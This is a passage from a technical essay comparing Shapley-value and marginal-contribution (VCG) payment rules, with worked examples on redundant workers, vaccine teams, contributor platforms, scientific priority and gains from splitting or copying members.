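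With more players, each player in turn accepts or rejects all the earlier prices and then offers prices to the next player. The last player chooses the option. A rejection cancels the earlier prices, and the procedure continues as if it had started with the player who rejected them. Each player can therefore secure whatever they add to the group of players who move later. These amounts add up to $v(N)$, so in equilibrium nobody gets more. If the order of play is random, each player's expected payoff is the average, over all orders, of what they add, which is their Shapley value.

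For Ana and Ben, the options are that Ana gets the 100 or Ben does. Whoever moves second can reject any prices and take the full 100, so a random order gives each an even chance of 0 or 100. They can remove this risk by first bidding over the order. Each names the payment they would want from the other for moving first, and whoever asks for less moves first. In equilibrium, both ask for 50 and end up with 50 for certain.

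The right to reject is essential. Without it, random order gives each person their average payoff over all the options plus an equal share of the remaining surplus, which is 45 for each sister. The players must also know one another's preferences, although an outside arbitrator need not. The model does not cover the workshop, because two groups in the model never gain by joining together, while the employer and a worker do.

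### Refunds that keep people honest

An organiser who doesn't know people's preferences can still return some of the money that VCG collects, as long as nobody's refund depends on their own report. *Optimal Decision-Making With Minimal Waste* (Cavallo, 2006) gives the example of housemates who own a car together and must decide who gets it on a Friday night. Suppose four housemates value it at 10, 8, 5 and 4. Under VCG, the first gets the car and pays 8, which the housemates lose as a group.

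Equal shares of the 8 would reward the second housemate for exaggerating, so Cavallo gives each person a quarter of the second-highest report among the other three. That report is the least VCG could have collected, whatever the person had reported, so the refunds never exceed the money available. The first two housemates each get back 5/4 = 1.25, and the other two each get 8/4 = 2. The refunds return 6.5 of the 8, or 81%, to the housemates.

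This table compares the net gains with those under the other rules:

| Value of the car | VCG | Equal non-separable contributions | Cavallo's refunds | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 4 | 3.25 | 4.83 |
| 8 | 0 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.83 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1.33 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 2 | 10 | 8.5 | 10 |

Everyone but the first housemate is redundant, and Cavallo's rule pays all of them something. But the amounts don't rise with what each person could contribute, since the housemate who values the car at 8 gets less than the one who values it at 4.

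The one-worker job works like the car, because the right to do the job and keep the 100 is worth 100 minus the worker's cost. If three people can each do it at no cost, each gets a refund of 33.3 and ends up with exactly their Shapley value. With only Ana and Ben, both refunds are zero. If Ana had reported a cost of 100, VCG would have collected nothing to refund, and because her refund can't depend on her report, it must always be zero. If Carl joins them and reports a cost of 100, the rule refunds 33.3 to Carl and nothing to Ana or Ben, and the other 66.7 is wasted.

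Later rules waste much less. Guo and Conitzer (2009), in *Worst-case optimal redistribution of VCG payments in multi-unit auctions*, made each person's refund a weighted sum of everyone else's reports and chose the weights to guarantee that the largest possible percentage of the VCG payment is refunded. In a lecture with the same title, Guo (2009) compared this rule with Cavallo's for a single item. With five people, Cavallo's rule wastes up to 40% of the VCG payment and the newer rule up to 27%. With ten people the figures are 20% and 1.8%, and with fifteen they are 13% and 0.085%. No other anonymous, deterministic rule that is truthful and efficient and never runs a deficit can guarantee a larger percentage refund than the newer rule.

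These results depend on what people want. If a buyer may value a second unit more than the first, no such rule can guarantee to return any of the money. Refunds are also harder to design for public projects, where Cavallo's rule returns nothing. Researchers have designed other formulas for these cases, most recently in *Asymptotically Optimal Public Project Redistribution without Bounded Precision* (2026). Each person's refund under those formulas still depends only on the other people's reports.

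### Honesty on average

An organiser who insists on an efficient plan and wants to share out everything has to accept a weaker guarantee of honest reporting. Arrow, and separately d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet, published a solution in 1979 that economists call the expected-externality mechanism. It charges each person the cost their report would impose on the others, averaged over what the others' costs might be, and gives the money to the others.

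Suppose Ana's and Ben's costs are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100. If Ana reports a cost of 50, Ben will do the job half the time, and his average cost when he does will be 25. Her report therefore imposes an expected cost of 12.5 on him, and she pays him that amount. In general, each of them pays the other $a^2/200$ for reporting a cost of $a$, and they split the 100 equally.

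Ana's expected cost of doing the job plus her payment to Ben equals the expected cost of getting the job done, whoever does it. She can't influence what Ben pays her, so her best strategy is to minimize that total, which she does by reporting honestly. Ana and Ben can each expect to gain about 33, compared with about 17 under VCG, and the payments always add up to exactly 100.

The guarantee holds only on average, and only if Ben is honest too. Suppose Ana's cost is 30 and Ben's is 50. If both are honest, Ana does the job, pays Ben 4.5 and receives 12.5, so she gains 28 and Ben gains 42. If she knew Ben's cost beforehand, she could claim a cost of zero, still get the job, and save the 4.5. *From the Social Choice Problem to a Collusion-Proof Tendering Mechanism* (2026) defines a stricter standard, under which an honest person can expect at least as much as if everyone were honest, whatever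 strategies the others use.

People can also lose. If Ana's cost is 90 and Ben's is 95, Ana does the job and loses about 35, while Ben gains about 45. In this example, each person still expects to gain when they know only their own cost. That isn't true in general, as *Balanced Ranking Mechanisms* (2016) points out, so some people may refuse to take part. The organiser must also know how likely different costs are.

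The mechanism doesn't determine what a redundant member should get. Splitting the 100 equally was a separate decision that doesn't affect anyone's incentives. If Ana received 80 and Ben 20, honesty would still be best on average.

### Two people with the same news

*Prediction Markets, Mechanism Design, and Cooperative Game Theory* (Conitzer, 2009) uses Shapley's averaging in an incentive scheme where an organiser pays people for information that helps forecast an event. Once the outcome is known, a scoring rule scores the forecast. The rule is "proper", meaning a forecaster gets the highest expected score by stating the probability they believe. One such rule gives $100 \times [1 - (x - p)^2]$, where $p$ is the forecast and $x$ is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't.

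Suppose the forecast starts at 50%. Two informants have the same piece of news, which alone would raise it to 70%, and a third has different news that alone would also raise it to 70%. Both pieces together raise it to 90%, and the event then happens. The score is 75 for the original forecast, 91 for 70% and 99 for 90%. Either piece alone improves the score by 16, and both together by 24.

| Rule | Each informant with the shared news | Informant with different news | Total |
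|---|---|---|---|
| Pay everyone as if nobody else had reported | 16 | 16 | 48 |
| Pay marginal contributions | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Shapley value | 6.7 | 10.7 | 24 |

Paying people separately costs twice what the information is worth. Paying marginal contributions, which Conitzer calls the pivotal information mechanism, gives nothing to the two informants with the same news, although without them the forecast would have been 70%. The Shapley version gives them 6.7 each and pays exactly 24 in total. (If the event hadn't happened, the news would have made the forecast worse and the informants would have had to pay.)

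Averaging over the orders still makes honesty best for each informant, but under stronger assumptions than marginal contributions need. In any one order, an informant receives the score of the forecast after their report minus the score before it. They can't change the earlier score, and since the scoring rule is proper, they maximise the expected later score by reporting what they know. This is true in every order, so it is also true of the average. It assumes that the others are honest and that the informant doesn't know what they will report. If one of the two informants had also learned the third's news, they would want to report that as well, because it would earn them money in the orders where they come before the third. They would have no reason to do this under marginal contributions, which make honesty best for each informant even if they know everything the others know, provided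 the others are honest.

Conitzer also gives an argument for the zero payment, based on two conditions that together single out the pivotal mechanism. First, an informant who is the only one to report must receive the whole improvement in the score. Second, an informant who reports two facts must get what they would be paid for one fact alone plus what they would be paid for the other if someone else had already reported the first. If both facts are the same piece of news, 16 must equal 16 plus the pay for repeating it, so a repeat must earn nothing. The Shapley version breaks the second condition, since it would pay two people 8 each for the same news.

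Information can also be complementary. Suppose two people each see one of two fair coins, and the organiser wants to know whether the coins match. Neither report helps alone, but together they answer the question and improve the score by 25. Paying each person their marginal contribution of 25 would cost the organiser 50, while paying them their Shapley values of 12.5 each would cost 25.

Conitzer considered these mechanisms impractical in their pure form because the organiser would need a prior probability for every possible state of the world. He suggested letting some people supply facts and others turn those facts into probabilities.

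### Paying only the people selected

The Shapley value can give money to a bidder who buys nothing, which would be odd in an auction. Lindsay (2017), in *Shapley Value Based Pricing for Auctions and Exchanges*, avoids this by averaging only over the orders in which all the losing bidders arrive before the winners. The losers receive nothing but still affect the price.

For example, a seller values an item at 10 and two buyers value it at 22 and 26. Selling to the higher bidder creates a surplus of 16, which the ordinary Shapley value divides into 10 for the seller, 4 for the winner and 2 for the loser. Under Lindsay's rule the losing buyer always comes first. If the seller comes next, the seller adds 12 and the winner adds 4. If the winner comes next, the winner adds nothing and the seller adds 16. The averages are 14 for the seller and 2 for the winner, so the winner pays 24, compared with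 22 under VCG.

In the workshop, if the employer picks Clara, Dan comes first in every order. The employer then adds 100 and Clara adds nothing, so both workers get zero again. But the rule can pay redundant members more than VCG does. Suppose the job takes the employer and any two of three identical workers. The job can be done without any one of the workers, so each has a marginal contribution of zero. Lindsay's rule puts the unchosen worker first in every order, and averaging over the remaining orders gives the employer 66.7 and each chosen worker 16.7. The unchosen worker gets nothing, despite being identical to the other two. Lindsay acknowledges that the rule violates symmetry and that the mechanism picks arbitrarily among equally good choices of winners.

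The payments add up to the whole surplus because losing bidders can't create any surplus by trading among themselves. If they could, they would be among the winners. But whichever of Ana and Ben isn't chosen could have earned the 100 alone, so Lindsay's rule would give both of them zero and leave the 100 undistributed. The rule also isn't truthful, because the buyer who values the item at 26 pays the midpoint between 22 and their own bid, and could lower the price from 24 to 23 by bidding 24.

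Balkanski and Singer, in *Mechanisms for Fair Attribution*, consider a buyer who hires people with a fixed budget and already knows their costs, so truthful reporting isn't an issue. The buyer chooses a group and divides the whole budget in proportion to the members' Shapley values within that group. A group is feasible only if each member's share covers their cost. Suppose one person can supply four items and another three, with one item in common, so together they supply six. Their marginal contributions are 3 and 2, which give neither person credit for the common item. The Shapley value splits that credit equally, giving them values of 3.5 and 2.5. With a budget of 3, they receive 1.75 and 1.25.

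This fairness may force the buyer to hire fewer people. Suppose the budget is 100, and three people would contribute 100, 100 and 90 independently of one another, at costs of 0, 52 and 48. A buyer who only covered their costs could hire all three and get 290. A buyer who has to pay Shapley shares can't hire any two of them. The first two would get 50 each, which is less than the second person's cost of 52. The third would get 47.4 alongside either of the others, which is less than 48. The buyer can therefore hire only one person and ends up with 100.

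Balkanski and Singer prove that this is close to the worst case when people are substitutes. Some feasible group always produces at least a third of what the buyer could get by paying only costs, and at least half if everyone has the same cost. With complements there is no guarantee. For example, if a job takes two people, and one has a cost equal to the whole budget while the other has none, the buyer can't hire both with equal shares.

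This protects redundant members only if the buyer hires them. Ana and Ben would get equal shares if both were on the job, but nothing obliges the buyer to take both. The method that Balkanski and Singer use to find a feasible group starts with the best group the budget could cover at cost. It then removes whoever has the smallest marginal contribution per unit of cost, until the Shapley shares cover the costs of everyone who remains. So if the shares don't cover everyone's costs at first, a redundant member with any cost at all is among the first to go. (The method also checks whether one person alone would be worth more than the remaining group.)

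Maniyar looks for fairness in auctions without using the Shapley value. He proves that when buyers are substitutes in his sense, one division in the core is more equal than all the others. For every $k$, its $k$ worst-off participants together receive at least as much as the $k$ worst-off in any other core division. In this division, the seller receives an amount $\sigma$ and each buyer receives the smaller of $\sigma$ and their marginal contribution, with $\sigma$ set so that the payoffs add up to the total surplus.

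Suppose one buyer values a painting at 60, and two others value a sculpture at 40 and 30. The total surplus is 100, and the buyers' marginal contributions are 60, 10 and 0.

| | VCG | Most equal division in the core | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller | 30 | 45 | 55 |
| Buyer of the painting | 60 | 45 | 30 |
| Buyer of the sculpture | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Losing bidder | 0 | 0 | 5 |

Maniyar's rule moves 15 from the buyer of the painting to the seller, but the losing bidder still gets nothing, as any redundant member does in the core. In the workshop, the rule would again give the employer 100 and the workers nothing.

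Buyers with large marginal contributions also have a reason to understate their values under this rule. Under Holmström's conditions, only VCG payments can be truthful and efficient and always give a division in the core. The most equal division is therefore compatible with truthfulness only if VCG always gives the seller at least as much as any buyer.

Maniyar instead proposes a bargaining game for people who know one another's values. The seller proposes a division, and a buyer who rejects it settles separately for the larger of two amounts. One is the share the seller asked for, capped at the buyer's marginal contribution. The other is what would be left if the seller took that share and every other buyer got the same share, capped at their own marginal contribution. Suppose the surplus is 100 and two buyers have marginal contributions of 60 and 20, so that the most equal division gives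 40 to the seller, 40 to the first buyer and 20 to the second. If the seller asks for 30 and offers the first buyer nothing, that buyer can reject and take 100 − 30 − 20 = 50. If the seller asks for 60, the first buyer can take 60. Either way, the seller gets at most 40, and in every equilibrium the players receive 40, 40 and 20.

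## Whether redundant work should be paid: effects on who joins

Many teams have no organiser who picks the members. People decide for themselves whether to join, based partly on the payment they expect, so a rule that pays redundant members may attract more of them.

### How many people join

Suppose a job is worth 100, one worker is enough, and the work costs each worker 30. Many people could join, and each can see who already has. Under the Shapley value, $k$ workers receive $100/k$ each. A second worker would get 50 and a third 33.3, so both gain by joining. A fourth would get only 25, so they stay away. Three people work at a total cost of 90, which leaves a surplus of 10, compared with 70 if only one had worked.

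The second and third workers add nothing, so whatever they are paid comes out of someone else's share. Lowering the cost of the work doesn't solve the problem, because people keep joining until the next person would lose money. The surplus therefore ends up no larger than the cost of one worker. If the work cost each person 5 instead of 30, one worker alone would produce a surplus of 95, but so many people would join that at most 5 would be left.

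Now suppose that everyone who joins receives their marginal contribution to the team that forms. The first worker gets 100 and gains 70. If a second person joined, both would be redundant, so each would receive nothing and lose 30. One person working is therefore an equilibrium. More generally, newcomers receive the value they add to the existing team, so they gain by joining only if the total surplus rises.

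Under the Shapley value, a newcomer instead receives the amount by which they raise Hart and Mas-Colell's potential. People therefore join until the potential minus the total cost stops rising:

| Workers | Potential minus costs | Actual surplus |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 70 |
| 2 | 90 | 40 |
| 3 | 93.3 | 10 |
| 4 | 88.3 | −20 |

With complements, too few people may join rather than too many, because a newcomer receives less than they add. For example, a job worth 100 that needs two people is worth doing if their costs are 60 and 10, but the person whose cost is 60 won't join for half of the 100.

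### When people have to choose at once

The good result under marginal contribution depends on people knowing who else has joined. Suppose Ana and Ben each have a cost of 30 and must decide at the same time, without talking. Ana working while Ben stays away is an equilibrium, and so is the reverse, but they have no way to tell which to expect.

If they are in the same position and reason alike, each will join with some probability $p$. Someone who joins gains 70 if the other stays away and loses 30 if the other joins too. In equilibrium these possibilities must balance, since otherwise both would always join or both would always stay away:

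$$70(1-p) - 30p = 0,$$

so $p$ is 0.7. Both of them work 49% of the time, and 9% of the time nobody does. The expected surplus is 0.42 × 70 + 0.49 × 40 = 49. Neither worker expects to gain anything, so all of this goes to whoever keeps the money that the rule doesn't pay out.

With only two people, the Shapley value compares fairly well. Each gains by joining whatever the other does, so both work, the job always gets done, and the surplus is 40. The comparison changes when more people could join:

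| People choosing at once | Surplus, marginal contribution | Nobody works | Surplus, Shapley value | Nobody works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 49 | 9% | 40 | never |
| 3 | 43 | 16% | 10 | never |
| 10 | 36 | 26% | 0 | 2% |

With ten people, each joins about a third of the time under the Shapley value and expects to gain nothing. The workers share the full value of the job, so nothing is left for anyone else either.

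A VCG organiser avoids this problem by collecting reports and choosing one worker. A sign-up sheet that everyone could see would do much the same. In the table, paying people their marginal contribution leaves at least 21 less than the 70 that one worker would leave, because people have to guess what others will do. An organiser can often prevent this with little effort. Under the Shapley value, a sign-up sheet would still attract three workers.

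### Three vaccine teams

Sometimes nobody can tell in advance which work will turn out to be redundant. *Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an online post by David Manheim, discusses the covid vaccines from AstraZeneca, Pfizer-BioNTech and Moderna. Each of them seems to have made little difference given that the other two existed, yet few people would say that all three were worthless. (Manheim adapted the example from one about Newton and Leibniz, who both invented calculus.)

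Suppose three teams are trying to develop a vaccine, and each has an independent 50% chance of success. The chance that a given team is the only one to succeed is 12.5%. Manheim worries that funders who credit each team with 12.5% of the value of a vaccine would count only 37.5% for all three and might fund none of them, even though the chance that at least one team succeeds is 87.5%.

A commenter on the post suggested some numbers. A vaccine is worth 8, however many teams produce one, and each attempt costs 2.

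| Teams that try | Expected value | Total cost | Expected surplus | Shapley value of each, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 7 | 6 | 1 | 1/3 |

The third team lowers the expected surplus from 2 to 1, but each team's Shapley value is 7/3 − 2 = 1/3 after subtracting the cost, so all three would join if they went by their Shapley values. The commenter had first written that each team's Shapley value would always be above 2, but accepted the lower figure after Vasco Grilo, another participant, pointed it out.

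Grilo also argued that beating zero is a low standard, because each team's share is only 7/6 of what it spends and people with a better use for the money should put it there. Counting those other uses raises the true cost of joining but doesn't remove the problem. If a team could achieve 2.2 by spending its 2 elsewhere, it would still join for a share of 2.33, although it adds only 1.

The teams can also go wrong if each considers only its marginal contribution. A team that expects both others to try would add 1 at a cost of 2, so it should stay out. If all three teams reason this way, there is no vaccine. The commenter replied that the 12.5% figure would then be wrong, since it holds only if the other two are certain to try. If the teams instead settle into a symmetric equilibrium like Ana and Ben's, each tries about 59% of the time and the expected surplus is about 1.7.

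The commenter suggested that the teams talk to each other. If they all want the same thing, they can agree that one or two of them will try, drawing lots if there is no better way to choose, without calculating anyone's Shapley value. Another participant pointed out that Shapley values always add up to $v(N)$, so people who want to maximise the total can work with $v(N)$ directly, but people who maximise only their own Shapley value may do completely redundant work for the credit. Derek Parfit's rescue cases, also mentioned in the discussion, raise the same difficulty.

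Manheim eventually agreed that Shapley values were the wrong tool and edited the post. But Manheim didn't think it was enough to tell people to estimate their own effect more carefully, because they still wouldn't know how to cooperate with groups they can't easily make agreements with. This seems right, but the table shows that the Shapley value doesn't solve this problem either.

Work can also be less redundant than it looks. One commenter doubted that America, China and Russia would have freely accepted one another's vaccines. If the commenter is right, three vaccines that seem interchangeable in a laboratory aren't so in practice, and $v$ should reflect that.

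### Rewards fixed before and after the outcome

A funder could set each vaccine team's reward before work starts, using the expected values in the table, or wait to see who succeeds. On average, this makes no difference to the amount under either rule:

| Rule | Reward fixed beforehand | Reward fixed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal contribution | 1 | 8 if this is the only team to succeed, otherwise 0 |
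| Shapley value | 2.33 | An equal share of 8 among the teams that succeed |

Each team has a one-in-eight chance of being the only one to succeed, so its average reward under the first rule is 1 in both columns. If all three teams succeed, marginal contribution pays them nothing, even though each had a positive expected reward when it decided to try. Someone who dislikes risk would much prefer the certain payment.

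People's decisions to join depend on the reward they expect at the time. If a funder surprises a redundant team with a generous payment after the work is finished, the payment can't have caused that team to join, but it may well influence the next teams, who will expect similar treatment.

Rewards decided afterwards may also follow people's impressions of who deserves credit. Ozerturk and Yildirim (2024), in *Regulating Spillovers in Teamwork*, analysed teams whose members help one another and receive credit after the team succeeds. They compared this credit with the most efficient shares a team could fix in advance. Members with more ability or lower costs get too much credit when teammates help one another only a little, and too little when they help a lot. The team may therefore do better by limiting communication between its members.

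### Contributors to a platform

Anagnostides and colleagues give the most detailed comparison of the two rules when people decide for themselves whether to join. A platform has a fixed budget $B$ to pay people who might supply it with videos, music or data. Contributor $i$ has a private cost $c_i$ and either joins or stays out. The platform can see who joined and how much value $v(S)$ each group $S$ brings, but its payments can't depend on costs. Contributors are substitutes, and nobody lowers the value by joining.

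The platform can pay contributors in proportion to their Shapley values within the group that joined,

$$p_i(S) = B\,\frac{\phi_i(S)}{v(S)},$$

or use their marginal contributions to that group,

$$p_i(S) = B\,\frac{v(S) - v(S \setminus \{i\})}{v(S)}.$$

Shapley payments always add up to the whole budget, $v(S)$. VCG payments add up to at most that much when contributors are substitutes, because their marginal contributions then total no more than $v(S)$. The two rules pay the same amounts if each contributor's value doesn't depend on who else has joined.

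Under the marginal contribution rule, there is always a stable group, meaning one that nobody gains by joining or leaving, as long as no single contributor costs as much as the whole budget. To prove this, Anagnostides and colleagues use the function

$$\Phi(S) = v(S) \prod_{i \in S} \Big(1 - \frac{c_i}{B}\Big).$$

A newcomer gains by joining if their payment is greater than their cost:

$$B\,\frac{v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)}{v(S \cup \{i\})} > c_i.$$

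We can rearrange this to

$$\Big(1 - \frac{c_i}{B}\Big)\,v(S \cup \{i\}) > v(S),$$

which is exactly the condition for $\Phi$ to rise when $i$ joins. In the same way, a member gains by leaving only if $\Phi$ rises when they go. (States with zero value need a small refinement of the argument.) There are finitely many groups, so $\Phi$ can't rise forever, and people must eventually stop changing their minds. In the job worth 100, with a budget of 100 and costs of 30, $\Phi$ is 70 when one person works and 49 when two do, so a second worker would leave again.

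However, reaching a stable group can take a very long time. Anagnostides and colleagues construct cases in which the number of changes grows exponentially with the number of contributors, even if each contributor costs only a tiny fraction of the budget.

#### An example with no stable group

Under the Shapley rule, there may be no stable group at all. Anagnostides and colleagues prove this with four contributors. Here is one version of their example, scaled to give whole numbers, with a budget of 60:

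| Contributor | Value alone | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Eva | 20 | 15 |
| Finn | 17 | 10 |
| Gita | 48 | 12 |
| Hugo | 41 | 20 |

Some of their work overlaps. The platform counts the overlap only once, so it subtracts 2 if Eva and Finn both join, 5 for Finn and Gita, 10 for Finn and Hugo, and 31 for Gita and Hugo. The Shapley value splits each of these losses equally between the two people involved. Gita always gains by joining, but the other three can go round in a circle:

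| Group | Value | Who changes their mind | Payment and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eva, Gita | 68 | Finn joins | 10.4 for a cost of 10 |
| Eva, Finn, Gita | 78 | Eva leaves | 14.6 for a cost of 15 |
| Finn, Gita | 60 | Hugo joins | 20.5 for a cost of 20 |
| Finn, Gita, Hugo | 60 | Finn leaves | 9.5 for a cost of 10 |
| Gita, Hugo | 58 | Eva joins | 15.4 for a cost of 15 |
| Eva, Gita, Hugo | 78 | Hugo leaves | 19.6 for a cost of 20 |

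After Hugo leaves, the group is back to Eva and Gita. Someone would also want to join or leave each of the ten groups not in the table. When Hugo joins Finn and Gita, he adds nothing to the platform's value but receives about a third of the budget. Finn's share is then too small for him to stay.

Under the marginal contribution rule, Eva and Gita would be a stable group. Either Finn or Hugo would receive only 7.7 for joining them. The platform would get a value of 68, compared with the 78 it could get if it knew everyone's costs and could choose the group itself.

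Anagnostides and colleagues found this result surprising because sharing by Shapley value guarantees a stable outcome in many related models. The guarantee fails here because the budget is fixed. If the platform paid contributors their Shapley values directly, every profitable decision to join or leave would raise Hart and Mas-Colell's potential minus the total cost, so people would eventually stop joining and leaving. When Shapley values are used to divide a fixed sum, a newcomer can lower everyone else's pay even without overlapping with them. Finn's arrival lowers Eva's pay by 3, although their overlap is worth only 2 out of 78.

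#### How much value the platform gets

Anagnostides and colleagues compare the value of a stable group with the best value that the platform could buy if it knew all the costs. Suppose no contributor costs more than a fraction $\lambda$ of the budget. Under the marginal contribution rule, the best value is at most

$$\frac{2 - \lambda}{1 - \lambda}$$

times the value of any stable group. This is close to 2 when every contributor is small. If nobody costs more than a tenth of the budget, the platform gets at least 47% of the best value.

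The proof starts from the people who stayed out. If $i$ didn't join, the payment on offer was no more than $c_i$, so with $x_i = c_i/B$,

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \;\leq\; \frac{x_i}{1 - x_i}\,v(S).$$

The people in the best group cost at most $B$ in total, so their $x_i$ add up to at most 1. Those of them who stayed out could therefore have added at most $1/(1-\lambda)$ times $v(S)$, and adding $v(S)$ itself gives the bound.

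No other fixed rule that ignores costs and always leads to a stable group can guarantee more than half. Suppose there are 18 contributors who each add 1, and the budget is 100. Nine have no costs and nine have costs of 10.5 each, so the platform could afford them all. Once the nine with no costs have joined, a tenth person can get at most 10 under any rule that treats equal contributors equally, so none of the others join and the platform ends up with 9 instead of 18. Anagnostides and colleagues extend the argument to rules that treat people differently. Nobody's work overlaps in this example, so the loss comes entirely from not knowing people's costs.

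The Shapley rule does just as well under a weaker notion of equilibrium. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, people's choices can keep changing, but nobody would have done better on average by always joining or always staying out. Contributors can get close to such an equilibrium by learning from experience, without knowing anyone else's costs. If $\lambda$ is below one half, the best value is at most $2/(1-2\lambda)$ times the platform's average value under either rule. The proof only requires each contributor's share of the budget to be at least their marginal contribution divided by $v(S)$. The Shapley value satisfies this whenever contributors are substitutes.

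These guarantees concern the platform's value, not the total surplus. If the job worth 100 attracts three workers, the platform gets the same value as it would from one, even though two people have each spent 30 on redundant work. So the guarantees don't contradict the earlier result that the Shapley value attracts too many people. A platform that cares only about its own value has less reason to mind the excess, at least until the wasted effort drives away contributors it needs.

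Parallel, a start-up building a search engine for AI agents, has launched a scheme that pays publishers when agents use their work and bases the amounts on estimated Shapley values. Such a scheme can pay publishers for pages that add little to what other publishers already provide.

### People who choose between projects

Redundant work does less harm if people would have spent the time working anyway. *Incentives and Efficiency in Uncertain Collaborative Environments* (Bachrach, Syrgkanis and Vojnović, 2013) models people who each divide a fixed amount of time among several projects, such as questions on a website or scientific papers. The contributors to each project share its full value, and each additional contribution to a project adds less than the one before.

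If everyone receives at least their marginal contribution to each project, every equilibrium provably produces at least half of the largest possible total. The Shapley value meets this condition, and so do some simpler rules, such as giving everything to the author of the best answer to a question when only the best answer matters.

In the proof, one person at a time switches to what they would do in the best plan, while everyone else stays as they are. Each person who switched would be paid at least what they added to the total. Because extra contributions have diminishing value, these additions sum to at least the best total minus the current total. In equilibrium, nobody gains by switching, so people's current payments must also sum to at least this difference. Those payments sum to the current total, so the current total is at least half of the best one.

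The loss can approach half of the possible output when people crowd onto the same project. Suppose ten people can each work on one project. The main project is worth 100 if anyone works on it, and each of nine others is worth 10. If everyone works on the main project, the Shapley value pays them 10 each, and nobody gains by moving. Together they produce 100, but they could produce 190 with one person on each project. If they were paid their marginal contributions instead, they would get nothing on the crowded project and would leave for other projects until one person remained.

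A longer report from the year before, *Designing Incentives in Online Collaborative Environments* (2012), considers rules that pay less than marginal contribution. If people receive at least a fraction $1/k$ of it, the guarantee falls from a half to $1/(k+1)$ of the best total. For example, if people receive half of what they add, a team might produce only a third of what it could. The report also finds that complements cause the opposite of crowding, because people prefer to work alone on small projects when they should join larger ones.

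The results change if effort has a cost. When each extra hour costs a person more than the one before, Bachrach and colleagues show that the group still achieves at least a constant fraction of the best possible surplus, regardless of the number of people. When every hour costs the same, the guaranteed fraction can fall in inverse proportion to the number of people. The job that attracted three workers shows the same kind of loss, because sharing leads people to keep adding effort until most of the surplus is gone.

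### Credit for discoveries

Scientists often work on the same problem at the same time, and usually only one of them gets the credit. Strevens (2003), in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science*, defended this practice, called the priority rule, as a way of spreading researchers across different lines of work. Rubin and Schneider, in *Priority and privilege in scientific discovery*, describe his version of the rule as rewarding achievement rather than effort, with only the first discovery counting as an achievement. Scientists weigh a programme's chance of success against their own chance of getting the credit. The most promising programme attracts the most people, but some scientists choose other programmes because there is less competition. Strevens argued that the rule works especially well when a second success adds little to the first.

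The priority rule gives nothing to a redundant second discoverer, but it differs from paying marginal contribution. If two people would both have made the discovery, each has a marginal contribution of zero, yet the first to finish gets everything. The rule pays each person for what they add to the work already finished. If all the competitors are equally likely to finish first, each can expect an equal share, which is their Shapley value. A race to do the job worth 100 would therefore attract three people with costs of 30 each, just as equal sharing did. The priority rule may spread scientists sensibly across problems and still attract too many to each one.

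Kleinberg and Oren, in *Mechanisms for (Mis)allocating Scientific Credit*, studied what happens when scientists who succeed at a project share its credit equally. Suppose two scientists are each certain to succeed at whichever project they choose, and one project is worth 100 and the other 40. Both choose the first, where they get 50 each, and nobody does the second.

Kleinberg and Oren showed that dividing credit in ways that look unfair can correct this. If the scientific community gave the smaller project 60 in credit, although it is worth only 40, one scientist would move to it. If the community instead gave a famous scientist 80% of the credit for any shared success, the other scientist would get only 20 on the larger project and would prefer 40 on the smaller one.

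The second remedy works even better when taken further. If the community ranks the scientists and gives almost all the credit for a shared success to the highest-ranked one, each scientist gets roughly what they add to what those ranked above them would achieve. When everyone has the same chance of success at any given project, self-interested scientists then divide themselves among the projects in the best possible way.

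This is close to paying people in one fixed order, which satisfies all of Shapley's axioms except symmetry. A fixed order works well for Ana and Ben when their costs are equal. If they know in advance that Ana comes first, she works and gets 100, Ben stays away, and neither has to guess what the other will do. The payments also add up to the value of the job. But Ben never gets anything, although he is identical to Ana. The order can also give the job to the person with the higher cost. If Ana's cost were 50 and Ben's 30, Ana would still do the job, and the surplus would be 50 instead of 70.

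Rubin and Schneider object that models like Strevens's assume everyone knows who was first. In practice, scientists tend to credit whoever they hear about first, so well-connected people have an advantage. In 1935, Grete Hermann found a flaw in a famous proof by John von Neumann, but few physicists noticed. John Bell found it independently in 1964 and got most of the credit. In Rubin and Schneider's model, members of a minority can lose out in this way without anyone being biased against them, and scientists may no longer divide themselves efficiently among research programmes.

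Romero (2017) makes a different objection, that the priority rule discourages scientists from repeating one another's experiments. A repeat that confirms the original finding looks redundant afterwards, but it may have been worth doing. Suppose a finding has an 80% chance of being right, and acting on it gains 100 if it is right and loses 100 if it is wrong. Acting on it straight away gains 60 on average. A reliable repeat beforehand would prevent the loss and raise the average to 80. Paying scientists their marginal contribution once the result is known would give them nothing for the 80% of repeats that confirm the finding and 100 for the 20% that expose an error. They could therefore expect 20 per repeat, which equals the average gain from doing it.

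## Splitting, copying and joining forces

Both rules start from a list of members, and so far each member has been one person. But someone may be able to enter under two names, share their role with a partner, or act with a colleague as a single member. These changes can alter the payments even when the team earns the same amount.

### Copying

Suppose Ana does a job worth 100 that nobody else can do. Both rules give her 100. If she enters the same work again under a second name, the team loses nothing if either name is removed, so each name's marginal contribution is 0. The Shapley value gives each name 50, so her total is still 100.

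Under marginal contribution, Ana would not enter a second copy of her own work, but Ben could copy it and enter it as his own. Her payment would then fall from 100 to 0, and he would get nothing either. Under the Shapley value, he would take 50 of her 100. *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (2026) calls this a copier attack.

Genuine contributors can also gain from copying themselves under the Shapley value. When Ana and Ben can each do the job, they get 50 each. If Ana enters under two names, each of the three identical members gets 33.3, so she gets 66.7 in total. If she uses $k$ names and Ben uses one, she gets $100k/(k+1)$. Ben can restore equal shares only by using as many names as she does. Under marginal contribution, they both get nothing however many names they use.

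### Splitting into people who can each veto

A member can also split into two people who are both needed, unlike copies, which can replace each other. Suppose a job worth 100 can't go ahead without a certain member, and that member arranges for a partner's consent to be required too. Each then has a marginal contribution of 100, so together they receive 200 instead of 100.

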